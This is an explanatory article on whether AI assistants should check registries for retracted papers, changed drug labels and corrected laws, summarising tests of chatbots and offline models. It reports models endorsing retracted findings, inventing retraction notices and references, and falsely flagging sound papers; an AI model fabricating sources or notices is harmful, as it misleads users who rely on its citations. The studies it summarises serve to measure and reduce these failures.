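# Should AI assistants check the current status of claims in external registries?

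## What a status check is

A status check is a lookup that shows whether a source or claim still stands. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text after training on many documents. The status of some of those documents later changes, as when journals retract papers, regulators add or remove drug warnings, or legislatures amend or repeal rules. Before or after writing an answer, the assistant (or the software around it) consults a registry, which is a maintained list of such changes.

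Suppose a user asks whether apple cider vinegar helps with weight loss, and how much. Probably the best-known study is a small clinical trial from Lebanon, published in *BMJ Nutrition, Prevention & Health* in March 2024. Overweight participants who took vinegar daily for 12 weeks lost 6 to 8 kilograms on average, according to Retraction Watch's *Study on apple cider vinegar for weight loss retracted* (2025). The journal retracted the paper on 23 September 2025, after statisticians tried and failed to replicate the results. BMJ Group, the publisher, asked journalists and others to stop using the findings. The researchers attributed the errors to honest mistakes and agreed to the retraction. An assistant working from the trial alone would still answer yes and give 6 to 8 kilograms as the likely loss, which matches the paper but misses the retraction.

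With a check, the assistant would instead explain that a widely reported trial found large weight losses, that the journal retracted it in September 2025 because nobody could reproduce the analysis, and that other trials point to a loss of about 1 kilogram. The 1-kilogram figure comes from *Vinegar Consumption and Health* (Shahmohammadi, Amiri Khosroshahi and colleagues, 2026), which pooled trials of several kinds of vinegar with 918 participants in all, none of them from the retracted trial. Finding it took a second search, because a retraction record doesn't supply a replacement source.

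AI assistants have given unchecked answers of this kind. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended one paper as the most directly relevant without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a molecule that regulates the immune response, it offered a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data.

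### Status and truth

The status of a document, warning or rule is whether it is in force, corrected, withdrawn or replaced on a given date. For example, the vinegar trial had not been retracted on 22 September 2025, but it was retracted the next day. Journal editors can also issue an interim notice, called an expression of concern, to point out possible problems before deciding what to do about them, or without ever deciding.

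A retraction doesn't necessarily mean that a paper's findings are false, because journals retract some papers for reasons unrelated to the findings. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the 2025 guidance from that committee (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct. The grounds for retraction include fabricated data and unreliable findings, but also plagiarism, duplicate publication and copyright infringement. If an author publishes the same experiment twice and a journal retracts the second copy, the evidence for the result is unchanged. A publisher that retracts hundreds of papers at once can also include honest ones among the fraudulent. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, acknowledged this in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, and the committee now recommends that editors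 offer authors who may be affected this way a fresh review before the notices appear.

Experts sometimes reject a retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), some of whom work in industry or as consultants, argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its retraction of a 2000 paper on the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate. Whoever is right about glyphosate, the paper remains retracted until the journal changes its status, and a status check should report it as retracted.

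The opposite case, a bad paper in good standing, is at least as awkward. James Heathers, a research integrity consultant, published an analysis of the vinegar trial's flaws in May 2024, two months after the paper came out. The retraction came sixteen months after his analysis, with no expression of concern in between. A check during that time would have found nothing against the trial, and the registry would have been accurate, because the paper's status had not changed. Andrew Brown, a biostatistician, told Retraction Watch that the delay left "a window of time when a reader may have been misled".

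A retraction is a reason to stop relying on a paper and to read the notice for the cause. It does not prove the paper's conclusion false, and a clean record is even weaker evidence that the conclusion is true.

Checking status settles much more for a rule than for a paper. The French text of an EU directive on working time in road transport, as first published, required employers to keep records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) lists this among several errors in acts still in force. Anyone who asks what the directive requires needs the corrected text, since no experiment could make "one year" the right answer. A drug warning falls between a paper and a rule. The current label settles what the regulator requires the manufacturer to tell patients, but the size of the risk remains a scientific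 question.

### Memory, retrieval and tool calls

Model memory is what a language model can state from training alone. The training data end at the training cutoff, and the model has no information about anything later. Thelwall (2026) notes in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* that the cutoff for Google's Gemma 3 is August 2024. Gemma 3's training data could therefore include the vinegar trial and the excited press coverage, but not the retraction. Even with a later cutoff, a model working offline could still miss the retraction, because such models often miss retractions made long before their cutoffs.

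Retrieval means fetching outside documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. This brings in newer text, but that text may not include a claim's current status. For example, a search for vinegar and weight loss can easily return news stories that still repeat the 2024 findings. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, such as a query containing a paper's code. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result. A status check can use either method, or it can be a plain lookup, in which a program reports exactly what the registry holds without using a language model.

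### Three kinds of registry

Retraction databases collect notices that other people write. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' rules in *Scientific Misconduct*, a paper's authors should ideally write its retraction. If they will not or cannot, the editor or another responsible person may do it. The notice must explain why the paper was retracted, and the paper stays public, clearly labeled as retracted.

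Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, gathers these notices from publishers' websites, scholarly databases and readers' tips. Crossref, the organisation through which publishers register DOIs (permanent codes that each name one document), acquired the resulting database in September 2023 and opened it to everyone. Crossref's documentation, *Retraction Watch*, explains that software can query individual papers over the internet, or a developer can download the whole file, which Retraction Watch updates every working day, and run a local copy. The status record for each paper gives its title and DOI, the type and date of the notice, the notice's DOI if it has one, and a list of reasons from a fixed vocabulary. The type can be a retraction, a correction, an expression of concern or a reinstatement, so the database can record when a journal reverses a decision. Crossref cautions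 that its coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less complete than its coverage of retractions, and the retraction entries also have gaps and errors.

In the United States, a drug's manufacturer writes its label and the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The FDA issues safety communications separately. The National Library of Medicine posts current labels on a public site, DailyMed. Other countries have their own regulators and labels, so the same drug can carry different warnings in different countries.

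Rule-makers publish the records of their amended and replaced rules. The European Union prints corrections, called corrigenda, in its Official Journal. A corrigendum leaves the original publication unchanged and states what people should read instead. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, also offers consolidated versions that include the corrections. Internet standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs, and the RFC Editor publishes lists of errors in them and marks some of these as "Verified". Gracia points out that if an answer repeats a mistake in the original official text, a careful reader who checks it against that text will find the same mistake and take it for confirmation.

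### The steps of a check

A complete check has six steps. For the vinegar question they run as follows.

1. Choose the claim. An answer about vinegar may contain a dozen statements, most of them harmless. The one to check is the figure of 6 to 8 kilograms, along with the trial behind it.
2. Find the record. The trial has an identifier, the DOI 10.1136/bmjnph-2023-000823, which belongs to no other paper. Searching by title is riskier. The US standards body NISO, in NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), tells publishers to put "RETRACTED:" in front of a retracted paper's title, and insists on the colon because some titles contain the word for other reasons. Its example is "Retracted Teeth".
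3. Judge the source. The journal's own notice is the primary source. A database entry or a news story repeats it, perhaps late or with mistakes.
4. Return the status: a retraction, dated 23 September 2025, because statisticians could not replicate the analyses and found multiple errors.
5. Revise the answer. The assistant can drop the figure, keep it with a warning, or look for better evidence.
6. Tell the user what changed and when. Someone who read about the trial in 2024 will otherwise wonder why the assistant contradicts the newspapers.

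The check can run before the assistant writes anything, on the documents it has retrieved, or afterwards, on the sources that a draft cites. Some research software already automates the middle steps. *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (2026) describes INSPECT-AI, a tool for people who compile systematic reviews of clinical trials. When the reviewer uploads a paper, the tool extracts the DOI and title, then queries the Retraction Watch database and PubPeer, a site where readers post criticism of published work. It displays the results next to a suggested verdict, and the reviewer decides. An assistant talking to a member of the public has no such reviewer, so it has to do the last two steps itself.

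An assistant can find a retraction and still revise its answer badly. Suppose it drops the retracted vinegar trial and instead cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. *Effect of Apple Cider Vinegar Intake on Body Composition in Humans* (Castagna, Ferro and colleagues, 2025), published on 19 September, four days before the retraction, reported an average loss of 7.45 kilograms. Its ten studies include the Lebanese trial, although the review's criteria excluded trials with adolescents and this one recruited from the age of 12. By citing the pooled figure, the assistant would still be relying partly on the retracted data. According to Science Editor's summary, COPE's guidance makes reliance on retracted work a ground for retracting a meta-analysis. Until a journal acts on that, looking up the meta-analysis alone won't reveal the problem, so the assistant would also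 have to check the included studies.

### Who should check, and when

The most demanding position is that an assistant should check every source it relies on, every time. The main argument for it is that a model has no dependable internal sign that a source has changed since training, so any rule for skipping checks must rely on the same outdated memory that makes checks necessary. The objection is that most documents never change status, so most lookups would add delay and return nothing. A clean result may also do some harm if the assistant or the user treats it as an endorsement.

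A more limited approach is to check only when an outdated answer could hurt someone and the sources change often, as with drug interactions or tax thresholds. This puts the effort where it is most likely to matter, but the assistant has to recognise those questions in advance, which can be hard. A question about vinegar sounds like casual talk about food, but Heathers told Retraction Watch that if the trial's figures were true, vinegar would be 50 percent more effective than drugs such as Ozempic. A reader who believed those figures might well act on them.

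Others would leave status checks to the user or to whoever curates the documents. American Nurse's *The Writing Mind* reports that updated recommendations already make scholarly authors responsible for checking their references. This rule suits an author with a reference list and a library login better than a chatbot user, who may get an answer that names no source.

The argument for relying on curators is that a label applied once serves every later reader. NISO makes publishers responsible for labelling a retracted paper in its title and on its pages, and for notifying the databases that carry it. Gracia, who co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses, similarly wants each document in training data to have a field that points to its correction or retraction, so that dataset builders can drop, replace or flag the old text. McIntosh and Agrawal would spread the responsibility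 more widely, among journals, funders and AI companies.

However, a label appears only on the copies that someone updates. NISO acknowledges that a publisher may not always know where related copies of a paper are, and that both people and machines may take a missing label to mean there is no concern. A label added today also doesn't correct a model that was trained on the unlabelled text last year, so that model needs to get the correction when the user asks.

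## What assistants say about status when no check is built in

Language models working from memory rarely recognise that a paper has been retracted. In April 2026 Thelwall published a test of OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B, three open-weight models that anyone can download and run offline. Thelwall gave each model the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether the journal had retracted them.

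The choice of papers favoured the models. The retractions were among the most widely discussed in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, and all happened before October 2023, at least nine months before any model's training cutoff. Even so, GPT OSS identified only 29 of the retractions (18 percent), Gemma 25 (16 percent) and DeepSeek 19 (12 percent).

The models mostly failed on the same papers. Of the 161 papers, all three models missed 125 and all three caught 14. If each model had missed papers at its actual rate but independently of the others, all three would have missed about 98 and caught fewer than one. Evidently, the training data the models share reflects a few of the retractions but not most of them.

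### Why memory fails in one direction

The opposite mistake, calling a sound paper retracted, was rare. Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 sound papers from eight journals. When the models had the full text, they wrongly called a paper retracted 55 times and answered correctly 48,977 times, an error rate of 0.11 percent. That rate excludes almost half the responses, which gave no answer or ignored the required format. When the models had only titles and abstracts, they made 28 false claims.

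A model that answers "no" to nearly everything will produce this combination of many misses and few false alarms. The models' explanations suggest that "no" was the default. The models often noted that nothing in the supplied text indicated a retraction, as if the question were about the text and not about what had happened to the paper since. The set of sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. The models can seldom identify a retracted paper without such a label, but when given the full text of these three, they got eight of the nine answers right.

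Thelwall doesn't claim to know why. The models' training data probably included news of these retractions several times, but the models may not have retained it, or may have stored it in a way that a title and abstract seldom retrieve. The balance of the training text probably matters too, because many pages repeat a famous paper's findings and most of them never mention a later retraction.

When a model did report a retraction, its explanation was usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma correctly flagged a well-known superconductivity paper as retracted, but attributed the retraction to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from and how the team took measurements and processed the data. For a sound mathematics paper, one model invented a retraction notice from a different journal, with page numbers,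 three supposedly plagiarised sources and a DOI ending in "xxxx", in which only the title was real. Thelwall's prompt had asked for the reason and a copy of the notice "if relevant", and a model trained on many such notices can easily generate another.

To test whether the false alarms reflected real flaws, Thelwall asked the models whether the sound papers contained clear errors of method. Gemma reported errors in at least 97 percent of the papers in every journal, and GPT OSS in more than 90 percent for most journals. Because the models reported errors in so many papers, errors can't explain why a model singled out 55 of them as retracted.

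At these rates, a "yes" is still of some use. Suppose someone asks an offline model whether each of 10,000 papers has been retracted, and 20 have. At the best rate Thelwall measured, the model would catch about 4 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 11 of the others. Roughly one flag in four would be right, compared with one in 500 for papers picked at random, so a flag would justify a lookup. A "no" would give almost no reassurance, since about 16 of the 20 retracted papers would also get one.

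### When nobody asks about retraction

Most users don't ask whether a paper is still considered reliable, so an earlier test, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), left that question out. Thelwall told Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that asking directly is "not what a user would do".

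The team collected 217 prominent papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or that had drawn serious criticism. The 161 papers in the 2026 test come from this set. In September 2024 the team submitted each title and abstract 30 times to ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and asked it to assess research quality by the standards of the UK's national research audit. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an error relevant to one. On a scale from one to four stars, 73 percent of the papers averaged three or more, which the audit defines as internationally excellent or better.

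Two other submissions mistakenly included a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and they averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model marked papers down heavily when the input included the notice, but its ratings otherwise gave little sign that a notice existed.

The training cutoff explains very little of this, because only 8 of the 217 papers drew their first serious concerns after the model's data ended on 1 October 2023.

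A quality score is an indirect test, so Thelwall and colleagues also extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since their findings might well be true. About two-thirds of the 610 answers described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research. Only 1.1 percent called it false. Some of the claims may still be true, but ChatGPT also affirmed the false claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The species rests on a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

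ChatGPT was more careful about some prominent health topics, expressing doubt all ten times for five claims, three of them about COVID-19. Either the training data contained a lot of argument about the pandemic, or OpenAI had added safeguards for it. Neither would help with a retracted claim about a less famous treatment.

### Medical answers that changed

Medical advice can become outdated without any retraction. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, updates many of them as new trials appear, and each update replaces the earlier version. A 2011 review, for instance, concluded that only larger trials could settle whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. The 2019 version concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and resistant bacteria become more likely.

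Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, gathered 512 questions on which Cochrane's conclusion had changed in this way. They had eight models label each treatment claim, without search, as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The models gave the outdated label in 32 to 41 percent of cases.

That result is easy to overstate, because random guessing among three labels would also pick the outdated one a third of the time. The models did little better than guessing on the current answers. Averaged over the three labels, they got 31 to 39 percent right, compared with 38 to 46 percent on the full set of 16,501 questions. Six of the eight models agreed slightly better with the old conclusions than with the new ones, while Llama 3.3 clearly favoured the new. The numbers alone therefore show that the models were unreliable where medical conclusions had changed, but are weaker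 evidence on whether they tended to stick with the old answer.

There is other evidence that models repeat outdated conclusions. When Vladika and colleagues read many of the models' explanations, they found that outdated references were the most common cause of wrong labels. Some of the reviews the models cited were a decade old. The researchers also searched the training text of OLMo 2, which its developers publish. The titles of older reviews appeared there more often than those of recent ones, presumably because websites and later papers had had more time to repeat them. Superseded conclusions therefore appear in that text more often than their replacements, even when both predate the training cutoff.

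When the team gave five of the models the abstract of the first result from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, their scores rose by 3 to 16 points out of 100, but none got above about 42. The first result isn't necessarily the latest review, and an outdated one could lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Products that can search

Commercial chatbots can often look things up, which should give them an advantage over offline models, but they may not use this ability to check for retractions. In June 2025, OpenAI's support bot told Thelwall's team that ChatGPT could look into a paper's status if the user raised it, but "won't independently alert you or filter out retracted research". The bot's answer is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, but tests from the same year support it.

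In the broadest comparison, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They took 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted, and asked five questions about each. They first used keywords to ask for an overview of the paper's topic and for relevant articles on it. They then asked for a summary of the paper by title, with any "RETRACTED" label removed. Finally, they asked whether the journal had retracted the paper, and why. A tool passed on a paper only if it answered all five questions correctly, and vague warnings such as "controversial" counted as wrong.

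| Tool | All five answers right (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in a topic overview without warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repeating the question (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

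The bottom three, all products for finding and summarising research, did worse than the general chatbots. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several research tools rely on their own databases, which may not pick up new retractions. A general chatbot with web search can reach the journal's page or a news story. A tenth product, OpenEvidence, which serves health professionals, did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers.

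Fifteen papers are too few to rank tools whose scores differ by one or two, and an all-or-nothing score doesn't show whether a tool failed one question or all five. The overview column is also more lenient than it looks, because a tool gets credit for leaving out a retracted paper even if it never found the paper. The gap between the two groups is harder to dismiss, because none of the three research tools produced a single full set of correct answers.

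MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports the same weakness with different papers. Its journalists asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers. Elicit referenced 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none mentioned a retraction. Consensus has since added retraction data, and it cited fewer of the papers in a later test. University of Tennessee researchers had earlier asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, about the same 21 papers. It referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

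ChatGPT cited few retracted papers partly because it cited few papers overall. A tool that searches the literature thoroughly will find more retracted papers, so the share that carries a warning is a fairer comparison than the total. ChatGPT included warnings for three of the five retracted papers it cited, while the four research tools included none for their combined 51.

Some tools try to keep retracted papers out of their results. Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers that OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, lists as retracted. That doesn't help when the user supplies the paper. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay points out that many research tools and chatbots accept uploaded PDFs, and that a file without a visible watermark or header may give the system no sign of a retraction. A copy of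 the vinegar trial downloaded in 2024 has no such mark.

### Finding a paper without flagging it

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether ChatGPT 4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 could find retracted stem-cell papers and whether they recognised that the papers were retracted. They turned the conclusions of 93 retracted papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that...?" The honest answer is the retracted paper, with a warning, so using the paper is not a fault, although Yao, Gu and colleagues sometimes treat it as one in their discussion.

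ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers. It mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper's table and text differ), and each time it also explained the reason and advised caution. Grok mentioned the retraction 32 times. The number of Grok's answers that used retracted work is 53 in one passage of the paper's text and 69 in its table. The lower figure can't be right, because the same text describes 59 papers that both Grok and ChatGPT used. *Dead Science Walking*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that carry out research, cites a total of 84 papers used by one or both assistants, which also fits only the higher figure.

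<br>

Grok warned the user in just under half of the 69 cases where it had the paper, and ChatGPT in a little over 60 percent. Both did far better than the offline models. ChatGPT was probably searching at least some of the time, because some of its answers to a separate set of questions included links. Searching could have helped, since a retracted paper's page normally carries a label.

DeepSeek found one of the 93 papers and didn't mention its retraction. In 82 answers it invented a reference instead, usually with a plausible title and later with authors, a journal and a year. A registry couldn't have helped with those answers, because an invented paper has no status to look up.

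Yao and colleagues also asked about 20 sound papers, and none of the three chatbots called any of them retracted. That result means little for DeepSeek, because it invented references for all 20.

### When chatbots accuse sound papers

False alarms become common when the prompt suggests that some papers may be retracted. Konradin Metze's group at the State University of Campinas in Brazil gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. Another 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and 32 were sound papers by other people named J. Boldt. The prompt came from an author who feared that some of the references might be retracted and wanted to know which.

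On average, the chatbots caught 42.7 percent of the retracted papers, according to Reis, Fago and colleagues' (2025) summary of the test, *Informações erradas, acusações falsas, linguagem ambígua*. Individual results ranged from none to 94 percent. The chatbots also wrongly flagged an average of 17.8 percent of Boldt's sound papers and 4.5 percent of his namesakes' papers. At those averages, about a third of all flags would be wrong.

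The chatbots that caught more retractions also wrongly flagged more of Boldt's sound papers (a strong correlation, R = 0.826). This suggests that many of them were going by his reputation rather than each paper's record. Even a chatbot that scores 94 percent on Boldt may have learned only to associate his name with retraction. The namesakes' results fit this explanation, since sharing his surname and an initial was sometimes enough for an author's paper to be flagged. It would also explain why false alarms were so much more frequent than in Thelwall's test, where the models saw titles and abstracts without authors' names.

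Three months later the group repeated the test on seven of the chatbots, using the original prompt and a shorter one. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots now hedged, describing some papers as "worth double-checking" or "high-risk". Metze considers such answers useless in practice. They are little help to an author who wanted to avoid checking 132 references by hand, but many of the chatbots also recommended PubMed or Retraction Watch's database. That is sound advice, and software around the model could follow it automatically.

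### Newer models

Companies have since replaced nearly all the commercial models in these tests, including ChatGPT 4o, 4o-mini and 5, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The tests of products also mostly used free versions. The scores therefore may not describe today's assistants, which may search more often and read what they find more carefully. The offline results will stay relevant longer because a downloaded model doesn't change after its release, and neither does any software built on it.

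There seems to be no systematic test yet of a model released in 2026. The most recent evidence, published in October 2026, is two questions that McIntosh and Agrawal put to ChatGPT. Two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a current product can still fail to mention a retraction more than nine years old.

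## Choosing claims to check and finding the matching record

A typical answer contains more claims than an assistant could sensibly look up, so the assistant, or the software around it, has to pick the few worth checking. It then has to find the registry entry for each one, often from a sentence that names no paper, label or rule.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running when:

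> chance the status changed × chance the lookup reveals it × chance the answer then improves × harm avoided > cost of delay + cost of false alarms

Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened, so the second is the chance that a lookup reveals a change, given that one occurred. The harm avoided is an average over everyone who would have received the outdated answer, including the many who would have ignored it. A false alarm is a warning about a source that is still good, for instance because the software matched the wrong paper.

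The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. They put everything in dollars so that the two sides can be compared.

| | Casual science: "Why do cats purr?" | Dosing: "How much of this painkiller can I take in a day?" | Compliance: "How long must we keep drivers' working-time records?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the status changed | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| Chance the lookup reveals it | 80% | 90% | 70% |
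| Chance the answer then improves | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Average harm avoided | $1 | $500 | $200 |
| **Expected benefit** | **$0.0004** | **$6.30** | **$5.60** |
| Cost of delay | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| False alarms (chance × cost) | 0.1% × $1 = $0.001 | 1% × $20 = $0.20 | 2% × $50 = $1.00 |
| **Expected cost** | **$0.011** | **$0.21** | **$1.05** |
| Check? | No | Yes | Yes |

The dosing check would still be worthwhile if label changes were twenty times rarer. The compliance check is more sensitive to the chance of a change and stops being worthwhile below about 1 percent, mainly because a false alarm could lead a company to rewrite a correct procedure. A lookup for the cat question would be worthwhile only if an outdated answer cost the average reader more than $27.

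The vinegar claim is worth checking, even though the question sounds as casual as the one about cats. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out that retracted papers are concentrated in contested or fraud-prone topics, and dramatic weight-loss results plausibly fall into that group. With a 2 percent chance of a change, $10 of avoidable harm, and the other figures the same as in the cat example, the expected benefit of checking is 8 cents and the cost is about 1 cent.

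Because the chances of success at each step multiply, one unreliable step can make the whole check worthless. If an assistant finds a retraction but doesn't change its answer, the lookup achieves nothing. False alarms also do harm that the table doesn't include, since readers who see too many warnings may start to ignore them.

Two research groups have proposed similar rules for web search. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) recommend weighing how likely an assumption is to be outdated against how much the answer depends on it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether the model needs help, whether the tool would improve the answer, and whether the improvement justifies the price. From a model's internal activity, they could predict fairly well whether it needed help, but not whether the tool would improve the answer, because that also depends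 on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. For status checks, this suggests measuring the second and third chances over many past lookups, since the model is unlikely to guess them well for a single question.

### Letting the model decide

The simplest approach is to give the model a lookup tool and let it choose when to use it. Its memory is a poor guide to that choice. In Thelwall's test, the best offline model recognised only 18 percent of a set of very well-known retractions. A model with a search tool can find a retraction it doesn't remember, but only if something prompts it to search.

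Phukan and colleagues tested whether models look up current information without being asked. They collected deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs, and asked about each in two ways. For example, one direct question asked whether Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died in March, was alive. The indirect version asked which veteran British computer scientists to invite to write a foreword for a book on programming languages. The team kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the dead person all three times it was asked with search turned off. If the model then left the name out with search turned on, it had probably found the news.

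At high reasoning effort, the models nearly always answered the direct questions about deaths correctly. With the providers' own search tools, the median drop in accuracy from direct to indirect questions was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 for departures from office. At low effort, the drops were 40.5 and 18.7 points.

Most of the failures on deaths happened because the model didn't search for them. Phukan and colleagues also ran the eight models in a common setup that logged every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three-quarters of the failures came from runs with no search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no searches for 23 percent of these questions, even at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it got 78 percent right, close to the other models. GPT-5.4 went from 35.5 percent to 94.5 percent when the researchers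 raised its effort setting, so search behavior can change a lot without a new model.

The models checked officeholders more often than deaths, possibly because officeholders change on a schedule. The test included no retracted papers, but retractions, like deaths, don't follow a schedule. Few papers are ever retracted, and nothing in a question about vinegar suggests that a paper on it has been.

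When the wording does hint at change, models usually search. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, such as who currently runs a company. In experiments from August 2026, the models searched for 87.5 to 93.9 percent of them, according to *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026). But only 61 to 71 percent of the answers were right, mostly because the models worded their queries badly or chose poor sources. The same models scored 85 to 91 percent with a separate Google search pipeline.

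Walters and colleagues also found that a model can search without opening any of the results. GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, opened no page in 53.6 percent of the cases where it searched. Asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, it ran one search, got 18 results, opened none and said yes, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. Across seven model setups given identical search results, answers were outdated 6.4 percent of the time when the model opened nothing, and 1.3 percent when it opened a page and cited it. Some of that difference may come from which questions led models to open a page. Still, a system that counts every search as a status check will overestimate how often it has checked a claim's status.

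### Searching too often

The same freedom also produces many useless searches. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 2,250 tasks, some easy enough to do unaided and others nearly impossible without a tool. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on the 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls as well as wasteful ones. For each call saved per task, Qwen3 4B lost 17 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

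Sun and colleagues had more success reading the models' internal activity before they answered. A simple classifier could usually identify which tasks needed a tool, and using it to steer the models cut tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. This method may work less well for status checks, because the hard knowledge questions in the test concerned invented people and events, whose unfamiliarity could show up in a model's internal activity. A famous retracted paper is familiar, so the classifier could indicate that no lookup is needed even when the model's information about the paper is out of date.

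Extra searches can also make answers worse. When Wu and colleagues had models describe 500 people, places and things taken from real chats, GPT-OSS 120B did well on 150 of them from memory, but forcing it to search lowered its score on 48 of those. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself. If it had searched only when hindsight showed that searching helped, it would have scored 0.94 and searched on 39 percent of the questions. It actually searched on 32 percent, so it searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong questions.

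Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but on unanswerable questions it lowered the share of responses that correctly declined to answer from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. For one model, o4-mini, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches while the cost kept rising.

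### Fixed rules and checking everything

A fixed rule, rather than the model, can decide when to run a lookup. For example, the software might run one whenever a DOI, a drug name or a cited regulation appears. Such a rule works the same way for familiar and unfamiliar items, and a developer can test it. It will also run some unnecessary lookups, such as checking the aspirin label when a user asks who invented aspirin. A more serious weakness is that many risky questions, such as "Does vinegar help with weight loss?", contain none of these triggers.

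Checking every claim would close that gap, but Phukan and colleagues explain that software can't list every claim, because an answer can depend on assumptions it never states. For example, an agent that recommends a speaker assumes that the speaker is alive, and it has to identify that assumption before it can check it. If the speaker fails the check, the agent also has to check the replacement.

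Papers are easier to check, because a draft has a finite list of references and each one needs the same lookup. Excess registry lookups also do less harm than excess web searches. A web search adds several pages of text to the model's input, some of it misleading, while a lookup that finds no record can leave the input unchanged. With a local copy of the registry, a lookup takes so little time and computation that checking every cited paper is reasonable, even when each one has a tiny chance of having been retracted.

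The evidence therefore favours fixed rules that require the model to check, at minimum, every paper with an identifier, every dosing or safety claim about a drug, and every legal requirement. The model can add checks when a topic looks contested, but it shouldn't be able to skip the required ones, because the tests above suggest that it would often skip checks that were needed.

### When to run the check

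A company can first check a claim's status when it adds documents to the collection its assistant searches. Checking at this stage doesn't delay the user, but the result goes out of date unless the company repeats the check. The US National Library of Medicine runs repeated checks on preprints, the manuscripts that researchers post before journal review. According to *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot*, its staff check weekly for withdrawn preprints and change the titles of any they find. They also check daily for retracted journal articles, including those with an earlier preprint in the library's databases. The research tools in Labenbacher and colleagues' test may have done so badly partly because they lacked such regular updates.

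Checking when the question arrives works well if the user names or uploads a paper. Otherwise it is too early, because the assistant doesn't yet know which sources it will use. In Phukan and colleagues' indirect questions, the name of the problem appeared only in the answer.

Most status checks are best done after drafting, when the assistant has actual sentences and references to check. The user has to wait for these checks, but running the lookups while the model is still writing can shorten the wait. Any new source added during the rewrite needs its own check.

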